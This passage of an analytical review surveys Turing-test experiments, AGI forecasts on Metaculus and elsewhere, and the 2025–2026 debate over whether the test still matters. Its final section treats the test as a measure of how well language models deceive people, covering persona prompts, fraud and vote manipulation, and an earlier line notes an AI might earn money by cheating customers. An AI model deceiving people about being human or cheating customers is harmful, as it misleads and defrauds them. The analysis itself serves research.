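| Canterbury | GPT-4-Turbo, formal student | None | 1 of 37 (3%) | 0–14% |

Small samples account for some of the apparent conflict. The intervals for Finland and for Restrepo Echavarría's games overlap, so those two experiments could have differed partly by chance. Chance can't explain the gap between Canterbury and the San Diego passes.

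The choice of standard for passing can't explain that gap either. GPT-4-Turbo fails every proposed standard, and GPT-4.5 with its persona passes every one that compares it with a human rival. The choice changes the result only for models that score close to 50%, such as LLaMa.

The prompt is the only cause that an experiment has isolated. In San Diego, GPT-4.5 faced the same pool of interrogators with and without the persona, and its win rate differed by 37 points, which could turn a pass into a failure. The Canterbury experiment used only one prompt in its games, so its results can't show how much that prompt hurt GPT-4-Turbo's performance.

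The effect of the model is harder to isolate. The machines that failed in Canterbury and in Restrepo Echavarría's games belonged to the GPT-4 generation, and those that passed were mostly newer. This suggests that newer models are better at the game, but the prompts and interrogators also differed between experiments. LLaMa-3.1-405B doesn't fit the explanation well, because it passed even though Meta released it less than a year after GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4's score in the 2024 two-party test also implies that it would win about 40% of three-party games with a slang persona, far more than GPT-4-Turbo won with a formal one.

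Time probably matters less than Temtsin and colleagues suppose. The Finnish games had no limit and took at least half an hour, yet the judges did no better than chance. But they asked a median of five questions per game, so half an hour there may have involved less questioning than 14 minutes at Canterbury. Hager and colleagues found that judges in the five-minute games did not do steadily better in longer conversations. Time could still have a moderate effect. LLaMa's win rate with Prolific workers was nine points lower in the 15-minute games than in the five-minute ones, and nobody has randomly assigned interrogators to different time limits.

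Studies disagree on whether familiarity with AI makes people better judges. In Zhang and colleagues' language tasks, 33 AI experts recognised machine answers more accurately than other people did. In the speech test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. But knowledge of language models had no consistent effect in the San Diego three-party games, and Finns who used chatbots regularly still took slang as a sign of a human. Familiarity may help only when it includes knowing what the latest models can imitate.

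The Canterbury interrogators were not AI experts, but they practised first, sat in a quiet room and played a single game with no time limit. Any of these conditions could have made them more careful than people playing several rounds online. The data can't separate the effects of these conditions from one another, or from those of GPT-4-Turbo and its formal prompt. To separate them, researchers would have to repeat the Canterbury game with a current model and randomly assign the prompt and time limit, with a few hundred games for each combination.

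## The Turing test in expert surveys and definitions of AGI

A model can pass one version of the Turing test and fail another, so a prediction of when a model will pass means little unless the forecaster specifies the version. An early survey of researchers barely defined the test. Forecasters later wrote detailed rules for it, and several included passing it in their definition of AGI.

### The AGI-09 survey

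*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference in Washington for researchers working towards AGI. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the others worked for companies or independent research organisations. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

Participants gave a best guess, and a range of dates around it, for when AI would reach each of four milestones:

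- passing the Turing test
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who is eight or nine years old
- doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize
- going beyond human intelligence.

For the Turing test, the median dates were 2020 for a 10% chance of a pass, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Participants moved their dates by only a few years when the researchers told them to imagine $100 billion a year in extra funding. (A typing error turned this into $1 billion for some of them.)

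Participants agreed that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other milestones, but disagreed about the order of the rest. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports some of their reasons. One expert thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that could do such science would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities" to seem human. Another thought that both required the same kinds of intelligence, but that the Turing test also required faking human irrationality, imperfection and emotion. Another expected the third-grade milestone to come first, because better language software might pass the exam without being as intelligent as a child.

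The researchers apparently thought of the Turing test as small talk, because they wrote that Nobel-level science might take much longer than holding a social conversation. The experts who ranked the test above a Nobel Prize clearly had something other than small talk in mind. When some participants asked which version of the test to consider, the researchers encouraged them to think of a one-hour test, since chatbots might find a way to game a five-minute one. They gave this advice only in conversation, so the 21 dates probably refer to several different tests.

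GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test in 2025, 15 years before the median date of 2040, but the researchers had steered people away from that version of the test. The Finnish games of 2026 are a closer match because they lasted 30 to 100 minutes, and the judges did no better than chance. However, there were only 36 games, and the judges asked few questions. The median date now looks too late, though nobody has run a large test of an hour or more that could confirm this.

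That error would be surprising for this group, because AI Impacts suspected that people who attend an AGI conference are unusually optimistic about AGI, which should have made their dates too early. Academics at a 2006 conference, most of whom did not work on AGI, had been much more doubtful. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% answered "never".

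The AGI-09 researchers also used the Turing test as a label for AGI. They asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an open-source project, the US military or a private company created "the first AGI that can pass the Turing test". They evidently meant a machine that could do more than chat. Four participants put the probability above 60% in all three cases.

### Three definitions on Metaculus

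In January 2020, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users to forecast a system defined by four abilities. The question originally had a more ambitious title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Under its original criteria, a single system must be able to:

- "reliably" pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, which required a program to fool half the judges
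- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so developers cannot simply join four specialised programs together. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress in the game. A public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers can settle the question. If people dispute the result, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice vote on it.

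A harder question followed in August 2020, on the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria. The Turing test lasts two hours and is adversarial, which here means that the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to unmask the machine. Participants can send images and audio files as well as text. The system must also:

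- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, when connected to suitable robotic hardware
- average 90% on a large collection of questions from many academic and professional fields, with at least 75% in every field
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

These criteria do not specify how many judges the system has to fool. It must be able to pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus' administrators consider the test well designed.

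Matthew Barnett wrote a more precise definition in July 2022 for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). It has no requirements apart from the Turing test, and Barnett offered it as a clearer definition of AGI. The test must be:

- long: the machine communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours
- informed: every judge and every human witness (Barnett calls them confederates) has an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails
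- adversarial: the judges and the confederates all do their best to make the machine fail.

The machine passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the confederates. The question resolves when someone publishes a credible report of such a pass.

Barnett's pass criterion is easier to meet than his choice of judges suggests. With five confederates, the machine passes if at least half the judges rank it above any one of them, so it fails only if more than half rank it last. Judges who were guessing would rank it last one time in six, so the experts could do so three times as often as chance would predict and the machine would still pass. With only one confederate, half the judges have to rank the machine above that person, as in an ordinary three-party test. The number of humans the organisers include could therefore decide the result.

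### The tournament and Samotsvety

The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar definition in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 89 experts discussed their forecasts in teams. For one question, they estimated when a single system would reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across diverse fields, solve interview-level APPS problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

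Rose Hadshar and the institute reported a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. The superforecasters' 90% interval ran from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' from 2029 to 2097. Only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered this question.

When the tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was 2040. That system must be able to assemble a model car, which is presumably harder than playing an old video game, yet Metaculus users expected it 20 years before the superforecasters expected theirs. The dates evidently depended more on who was forecasting than on the definition.

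Some tournament participants expected the Turing test requirement to be met early. One team wrote that if language models kept improving as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-3, a machine might meet it within a decade. Others pointed instead to about 75 years of optimistic AI predictions that had failed to allow for obstacles.

The optimists have been more accurate so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more recent forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Those forecasts were not from the tournament, but the finding gives some reason to expect that 2060 will also prove too late.

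At a meeting in January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety defined AGI solely by an adversarial Turing test. The machine competes against a person whose general knowledge is in the top 5% of the population and who can consult experts on various topics (Samotsvety, 2023). Judges therefore can't identify the machine just by how much it knows, since a human with access to experts may know as much.

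To pass, the machine must seem more human than at least a third of the confederates to at least half of the judges. With three confederates, this is the same as Barnett's rule, because both require the machine to outrank one of them. With five, the machine must outrank two, while Barnett's rule still requires only one.

| Samotsvety's forecast | Average of eight forecasters | Range |
|---|---|---|
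| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 31% | 20–40% |
| Chance of AGI by 2050 | 63% | 44–75% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 81% | 67–93% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 50% | 2041 | 2034–2060 |

Samotsvety warned that its good track record came mostly from questions that resolve within 12 months. It also told its members to apply the definition "in spirit", to avoid arguments over unusual cases. That is sensible if the aim is to forecast powerful AI, but it makes the numbers hard to check, because a forecaster might count a machine that never passes the test.

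### How the dates moved

For each question, Metaculus publishes a community median, which is the middle forecast among its users. According to one of the tournament's teams, the median date for weakly general AI moved about six years closer during 2022. At one point after that it was 18 October 2025, but it then moved to a later date.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Long, informed, adversarial test | First general AI system |
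|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | – | 2040 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 10 March 2029 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 10 May 2029 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | – | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | – | October 2032 |
| Undated, after June 2026 | 3 September 2027 | – | 8 November 2030 |

The undated values come from a Metaculus list on which both questions have more comments than they had in June 2026. It isn't clear whether these values are newer than the July ones. If they are, users have moved both forecasts to much earlier dates.

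The forecast date for weakly general AI slipped by 14 months between August 2025 and June 2026, even though models improved. This happened partly because the question was still open. When a predicted event fails to happen, forecasters have to move the probability they gave to past dates into the future, even if they have learned nothing discouraging.

The size of this effect can be estimated from a Metaculus forecast. In August 2025, users gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, a 50% chance by 19 April 2027 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. Linear interpolation between these dates puts about a 34% chance on arrival before 20 June 2026. If weakly general AI has not arrived by then, 66% of the probability remains, and the new median is the date by which the original forecast reached 34 + 33 = 67%. This moves the median from April 2027 to the spring of 2029.

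Metaculus's actual median in June 2026 was 23 June 2028, almost a year earlier. Users therefore seem to have become more optimistic, despite the later date. However, unrevised forecasts could produce the same pattern, and the published medians are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Barnett's question attracts much less attention than the other two. Between August and October 2025, its median moved by two months and its total number of forecasters rose from 174 to 175. In November, the Metaculus forecast was still 10 May 2029, with an interquartile range of November 2026 to October 2033. This implies only about a 55% chance before 2030, compared with 85% on the same platform for the Kurzweil–Kapor wager. Barnett's use of expert judges could explain some of the difference, but his pass criterion is easier to meet, so a 30-point gap is hard to justify.

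Traders in Manifold's market "AGI When?" predict the year in which a system will be able to pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. The market's creators refer traders to the rules of Barnett's question and of the wager, and describe their own criteria as a draft. Because the system only has to be capable of passing, holding a test may not be necessary.

The headline date on this Manifold market is a poor guide to what traders believe. It was 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 in May. The date is an average of all the possible years, weighted by their probabilities, so a small chance of a very late year can move it a long way. When it stood at 2031, one trader added up the probabilities and found a 62% chance of a pass by the end of 2029.

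The 2046 figure also conflicts with Manifold's market on the wager, where traders gave a machine a slightly over 50% chance of passing by 2029. A machine that won Kurzweil the wager would also count in "AGI When?", so even if traders put all the remaining probability on 2050, the last year available, the average would be only about 2039. The jump to 2046 probably reflects mispriced years that nobody had bothered to correct.

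### Which requirement is hardest

One of the four requirements for weakly general AI may keep the definition from being met for years, and forecasters disagree about which one. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) singles out the Turing test because it is the only adversarial requirement. A judge who notices a weakness can spend the rest of the conversation on it, while the questions on an SAT paper stay the same whatever the candidate's weaknesses are.

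Some of these weaknesses have nothing to do with intelligence. For example, commercial chatbots refuse certain requests, which helped some players in AI21's game spot bots. A developer could train a version that doesn't refuse them, but would have to want the model to pass the test.

A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* instead bet against an early date because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. This is also plausible, since a company that sells a chatbot has little reason to teach it to play an Atari game from screen images, and the question stays open until a single system has all four abilities. The two arguments are independent, but in both the difficulty is that the criteria require a demonstration no company needs to give.

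None of the reasons that Metaculus users listed beside the question in October 2025 concerned the Turing test. They included a war over Taiwan, delays in connecting data centres to the electricity grid, export controls on chips, and a joke about an AI studying art in Vienna.

A system might meet the other three requirements without having general ability. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, a contribution to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, describes a hypothetical developer who fine-tunes GPT-5 on SAT problems, WinoGrande questions and *Montezuma's Revenge*. One set of parameters would handle all three, so the system would count as unified, even though the extra training might make it worse at everything else. The Turing test is the best protection against this strategy, because the developer can't know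 in advance what the judges will ask.

### The test as a substitute for AGI

The main argument for building a Turing test into a definition of AGI is that judges in a live test can write new questions every time. Developers can train a model for a published benchmark, or its questions can leak into the training data, as happened with the Winograd Schema Challenge. According to Metaculus' description, quoted on Manifold, passing a high-quality test would require extensive knowledge of the world, mastery of language, common sense, reasoning at least as good as a person's, and great skill at deception.

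An AI does not need to be good at deception to be useful or powerful. It could do most of the world's office work without being able to hide that it is a machine. Samotsvety acknowledged that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable. In 2010, Goertzel and colleagues similarly saw no compelling reason to spend time and money teaching a computer to disguise its abilities.

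Conversely, a machine might pass an adversarial test but cost too much to replace human workers, or regulators might restrict its use. It might also hold an excellent two-hour conversation but be unable to finish a month-long project.

The tournament's participants apparently thought a gap of this kind was likely. The median superforecaster who had answered the earlier question expected a system that could pass the two-hour test, and meet the other three requirements, by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants about AGI in an economic sense, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the experts gave it 25%.

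The comparison is imperfect because more than twice as many superforecasters answered the later survey, and they did so without rewards for accuracy or discussion with their teams. But a difference this large suggests that many forecasters would not treat a pass as a sign that AI was about to transform the economy.

A forecaster who cares about economic effects can ask about them directly. Barnett has another Metaculus question on the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its level in every previous year. This is easy to measure and doesn't depend on how lenient a judge is. But it may give very little warning, since energy use would rise only after people had built and deployed the machines.

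If a machine passed the Turing test under Barnett's conditions, in which experts question it for two hours, that would be strong evidence of broad knowledge and reasoning, because tricks of style would probably not fool the experts for that long. A failure would be much weaker evidence that the machine lacked these abilities, since the judges might have recognised it by a habit of phrasing or by knowledge no person has. A predicted date for a pass is therefore best read as a date by which AI will probably have broad abilities in conversation, and it is a poor estimate of when those abilities, or their economic effects, will first appear.

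### From a silver-type pass to AGI

Metaculus also has a question on the time from a machine passing a silver-type Turing test to AGI. In November 2025, the median forecast was 1.3 years, with the middle half of the forecast running from 1.06 to 2.53 years. Only 41 people had contributed, compared with about 1,700 for the question on weakly general AI.

The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, so no contest now awards a silver medal, and what counts as an equivalent is a matter of judgment. On a simple reading, GPT-4.5 qualified in March 2025, when it won more than half of its three-party games. Adding 1.3 years gives July 2026. That month, Metaculus users' median date for the first general AI system was still in the 2030s, so they did not think AGI had arrived.

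The 41 forecasters may have regarded five-minute games with students and paid volunteers as too easy to count, which is reasonable. But the short gap is hard to reconcile with the larger questions. In October 2025, the medians for weakly general AI and the first general AI system were more than five and a half years apart, and a system needs a silver-type pass to qualify even as weakly general. The forecasters may have been imagining a less demanding form of AGI or a much harder silver test.

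## The dispute since 2024 over whether the test is still a milestone

Forecasters still include the Turing test in definitions of AGI, but many researchers no longer think a pass means much. Some would drop the test, some think it now measures how human a machine seems, and some want it run more strictly. A group of academics in San Diego accepts that machines have passed and treats this as a small part of the evidence that human-level AI already exists.

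### Calls to retire the test

On 2 October 2025 the Royal Society in London hosted a meeting, organised with the University of Southampton's Web Science Institute, for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper (ACM, *Turing Test 75th Anniversary Celebration*, 2025). Paul Marks reported in Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* that the speakers thought the test had become an unhelpful distraction. Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, called their judgment fairly unanimous.

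Their main reason was that people are easy to fool. Wendy Hall, who directs the institute, said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, recalled Joseph Weizenbaum's shock at the "powerful delusional thinking" that ELIZA could very quickly produce in normal people. Kay suggested that papers should have a half-life, and that Turing's needed a fairly short one.

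ELIZA is a poor example here because the people who confided in it weren't trying to unmask it, and it did badly in San Diego, where the interrogators were trying to. People do misjudge some machines, but that is a narrower complaint than Hall's.

Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, argued that Turing never expected people to take his paper so seriously. She counted seven different imitation games in it and cited his student Robin Gandy, who remembered that Turing wrote it quickly, regarded it as propaganda and read the punchier passages aloud. But a test can be useful whatever its inventor intended. Dillon made a stronger argument when she said that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations. This limits what we can conclude from a pass, but it doesn't obviously justify abandoning the test.

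Gary Marcus told the meeting that society was placing "truly massive bets" on AGI being close, partly because language models arguably do pass the test. It is hard to know how many investors reason this way, but few AI researchers do. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary of a *Science* article published by the Cambridge research centre CHIA, the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, though its focus on human-like intelligence still influences discussions of AGI. Retiring the test would therefore change headlines and forecasting questions more than research.

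### Short tests with untrained judges

Marcus had already objected to the claim that GPT-4.5 passed in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*. He argued that the experimenters had made the test too easy, since a machine that fools many people for a few minutes might not fool a trained judge for hours. He added that ChatGPT without a persona lost to ELIZA, but that is true only of GPT-4o, and the difference was too small to mean much.

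Whether five minutes with students and paid volunteers should count as a pass depends on which test the machine is said to have passed. GPT-4.5 fulfilled Turing's five-minute forecast, but it has not met the terms of the Kurzweil–Kapor wager or of Matthew Barnett's question about expert judges. Turing set no rule about length or expertise that would prevent the San Diego result from being a pass of some kind. But Marcus is right that people who hear only the word "passed" will imagine a harder test.

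Marcus also wrote that he wouldn't care much even if the bar were higher, because he thinks the test measures human gullibility. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint about untrained judges. An expert with several hours is about the least gullible judge possible, so if a machine fooled one, gullibility would be a weak explanation.

### Humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen defend the San Diego result as a genuine pass but do not treat it as proof of intelligence. Benjamin Bergen told UC San Diego that machines already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so brainpower is no longer the issue. GPT-4.5 won by making mistakes as a person would, and he doubted that Turing had this in mind. In Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, Jones accepted that the test takes a "super behaviorist" view of intelligence and that people might reasonably want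 further conditions.

On this account, the machines have changed while the test's rules have stayed the same. An interrogator looks for whatever difference between people and machines is easiest to see. In 2020, the easiest was that GPT-3 would give a number when asked how many eyes a blade of grass has, so passing would have required better reasoning. Once models could reason well enough for small talk, the easiest differences to see were tone, length and spelling, so passing came to depend on those, at least with interrogators who did not push further.

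The claim that the test measures humanlikeness fits the games played so far well, but it may not hold for a two-hour interview with an expert. A more demanding interrogator could make the result depend more on reasoning again.

### Running the test by Turing's rules

Temtsin, Proudfoot, Kaber and Bartneck, who ran the Canterbury experiment, reject the calls to retire the test. They argue that it remains central to AI if experimenters follow Turing's instructions, and that claims of a pass have come from trials that did not follow them. If they are right, those claims are not a reason to discard the test.

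Their position is a better answer to those who say machines have already beaten the test than to Dillon, who thinks a pass would prove little in any case. Stricter rules weaken her objection only if they change what a pass would show. Letting interrogators take as long as they like could do that. Measuring how often men pass as women probably couldn't, since it changes the pass mark but not the machine's task. The Finnish games also showed that removing the time limit doesn't guarantee that a machine will fail.

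### The Nature comment of 2026

In February 2026 Nature published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?", a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, who is not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test experiments. They answered yes. Their argument, as Erika Johnson of UC San Diego and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* present it, goes roughly like this:

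1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. It needs breadth, meaning ability in many fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.
2. It need not be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or surpass people. No individual person is perfect or universal, and we still call people intelligent.
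3. We judge other people's intelligence from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines in the same way.
4. Judged in this way, current language models show as much breadth and depth as we ask of people.
5. Therefore current language models have general intelligence.

The fourth step rests on three levels of evidence, each more demanding than the last:

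- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues say that leading models meet the first two levels. They don't require the third, because hardly any human meets it.

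At the AGI-09 conference, one expert expected Nobel-quality science to be easier for a machine than passing the Turing test, but the Nature comment places conversation at the entry level and great science at the top. The entry level also doesn't seem to require deception, so a chatbot that admits to being a chatbot could meet it. If so, GPT-4.5's win rate adds very little to the argument, which depends almost entirely on the expert level.

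### Replies to the comment

Several philosophers attacked the definition. Daniel Story pointed out at Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, yet dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. If controlling a body is a cognitive task, a system that can't do it falls short by their own standard. They could reply that moving one's limbs isn't a cognitive task, but then they would have to say what "cognitive" means. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, complained that they never define the word, and that their definition of AGI is circular if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence".

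*Turing cycles* (2026), a short response on a philosophy blog, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so "yes" and "no" can both be correct in some sense when people ask whether AI has reached it. This is plausible, and it makes it difficult to put a date on AGI. A forecaster can avoid the problem only by listing the abilities that count, as the Metaculus questions do.

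The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued against the third step, starting from a lookup table of the kind Ned Block had described. He said it is fair to treat people and machines differently, because when we credit another person with intelligence, our knowledge that a human brain produced the answer is relevant evidence. We can tell at a glance that fruit in a shop grew on a plant, but we'd be foolish to trust a glance if we knew that many people had been making imitations.

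Maudlin is right that a machine's history matters. A gold medal from a model trained on enormous numbers of competition problems is weaker evidence of general reasoning than the same medal from a teenager. But he also said that no performance could persuade him by itself, and that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being bigger than the visible universe. This argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

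Feser compared AI to stage magic. However good the trick, we know that Penn and Teller aren't doing real magic, because we know the sort of methods they use. Similarly, he argued, computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. The analogy would work if we knew which methods produce real understanding and could see that computers lack them. On Feser's theory, intelligence consists of forming concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from them, but a defender of AI can ask why a machine couldn't do those things. One of his readers also asked how people learn meanings, since they too have only sounds, marks and other people's behaviour to go on.

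The fourth step drew a more empirical reply. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks is poor evidence of general ability because developers train models on the benchmarks or similar material, and performance can then drop when conditions change slightly. They also said that models lacked persistent goals, struggled with long chains of reasoning and relied on people to set up and correct their work. These are the right things to check, though the results can change with each new model.

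Some of their other evidence is less convincing. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But firms' use of AI also depends on cost, law and habit, so the estimate is weak evidence of how intelligent AI is.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment while the models stayed confident. They conclude that similar behaviour can hide different processes. But the experimenters found this difference by measuring confidence, which is itself a kind of behaviour, so the result is a better argument for more searching tests of behaviour than for looking beyond behaviour.

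One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) wrote that models reportedly decide cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written opinions and judges don't write down all their reasons. This is close to what Mitchell Kapor expected in 2002, and it suggests where an expert interrogator might look for gaps.

### Moving the goalposts

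The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in a 2024 essay for Science that people's ideas of intelligence change once machines succeed at something. Chess is the usual example. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, most people decided that playing chess well does not take much general intelligence.

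Defenders of AI call this moving the goalposts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that people have also lowered the standard for AGI, under commercial pressure. They say the term originally meant robust competence in new and varied environments, but has been weakened to mean good benchmark scores or economically useful work.

Some critics of the Turing test have not changed their position. Block rejected it as a measure of intelligence in 1981. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford wrote in 1995 that passing it was not a sensible goal for AI, and Marcus made much the same complaint about Eugene Goostman in 2014 as he did about GPT-4.5. People who praised the test until a machine passed it have a greater need to explain why they changed their view.

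They may still have a good explanation. A test is partly a guess about what success requires, and seeing how a machine succeeds can show that the guess was wrong. Nobody in 1950 could have known that a paragraph describing an introvert who uses slang would double a machine's win rate. The AI researcher François Chollet gave a more general reason in 2019, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises. He argued that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data even if the system has no general capacity to reason. If so, a test loses value as developers prepare for it, and researchers have to keep writing new ones.

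But anyone who comes to believe that a machine can converse convincingly without general intelligence must also stop treating bad conversation as proof that general intelligence is missing. Both GPT-3's blunders and GPT-4.5's success are then weaker evidence about general intelligence. It is fair to accuse critics of moving the goalposts if they still cite the old failures but dismiss the new successes.

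Naming the next test before a machine passes it also helps. Marcus did this with his "comprehension challenge", in which a system has to follow a television programme or video it has never seen and answer questions such as which character is lying to whom and why. The organisers would need fresh questions each time, because analyses of popular shows appear online within hours. Marcus put the cost at $25–50 million and offered to bet that no system then available would come close to human performance. Feser holds that no performance would count, so he can't be accused of moving the goalposts, but his position also gives forecasters nothing to predict.

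### Earning money and finishing long tasks

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a replacement for the Turing test in 2023. In his test, someone gives an AI $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The AI would have to find a product, have it manufactured, advertise it and respond to poor sales, with a little human help for legal formalities.

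Suleyman's proposal would test directly whether a machine that talks well about running a shop can also run one. A plan that sounds sensible in conversation earns nothing if the supplier delivers late. The test is also so hard that most people would fail it.

The million-dollar test has its own problems. One lucky product could earn the million, so organisers would need to run many attempts and count the failures. An AI might also make the money by cheating customers. And the test gets harder as AI improves, because rival AIs would be selling in the same market, so a system that could have passed in 2026 might fail if the same system were tested in 2030.

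Other forecasters now measure the length of the tasks an AI can complete. The research organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve to the model's results to find its time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model completes 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 20% of those that take four hours, its time horizon is one hour, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

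A time horizon suits forecasters better than a win rate in some ways. It can keep growing from minutes to months, so forecasters can fit a trend to it, whereas a win rate that rises above 50% doesn't show that a machine has become more capable. A time horizon also measures whether a model can notice its own mistakes and recover from them, which four replies in a chat hardly test.

The measure depends heavily on the tasks. Software is easy to score because a program either passes its checks or doesn't, but much office work has no such checks and involves other people, so a one-day horizon in software doesn't imply a one-day horizon in management. A model that succeeds half the time is also too unreliable for most jobs. Organisers have to keep finding longer tasks and paying people to do them, or the set will become too easy to measure newer models.

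### The test as a measure of deception

As other measures replace the Turing test for tracking general ability, some researchers see a different use for it, as a test of how well models deceive. Jones told UC San Diego that it is "a game about lying for the models", and that they seem to be very good at it. The Canterbury researchers doubt that machines have passed a proper test, but they also regard a pass as a red flag for deception.

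Many objections to the test lose their force when it is used to assess how well models can deceive people. GPT-4.5's result is weaker evidence of intelligence because people wrote its persona prompt, but a fraudster can write a prompt too, so the score with the persona is the relevant one for fraud. Untrained interrogators and short text conversations are also appropriate, since most victims of fraud are untrained and many frauds begin with a few minutes of text. Bergen mentioned bots that might persuade people to give away their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product.

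The test probably understates the danger in one respect, because every interrogator knows that one witness is a machine, while people chatting online usually have no such warning. It overstates the danger in another respect, because a fraudster must also persuade the victim to do something, while interrogators in San Diego only had to click on a window. The test also cannot show whether a model would deceive anyone on its own initiative, because the experimenters told it to pretend to be human.

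A pass mark of 50% also makes little sense here, because a fraudster can make money with a much lower pass rate. Someone who sends a million messages could profit even if only one recipient in a hundred took the sender for a human.
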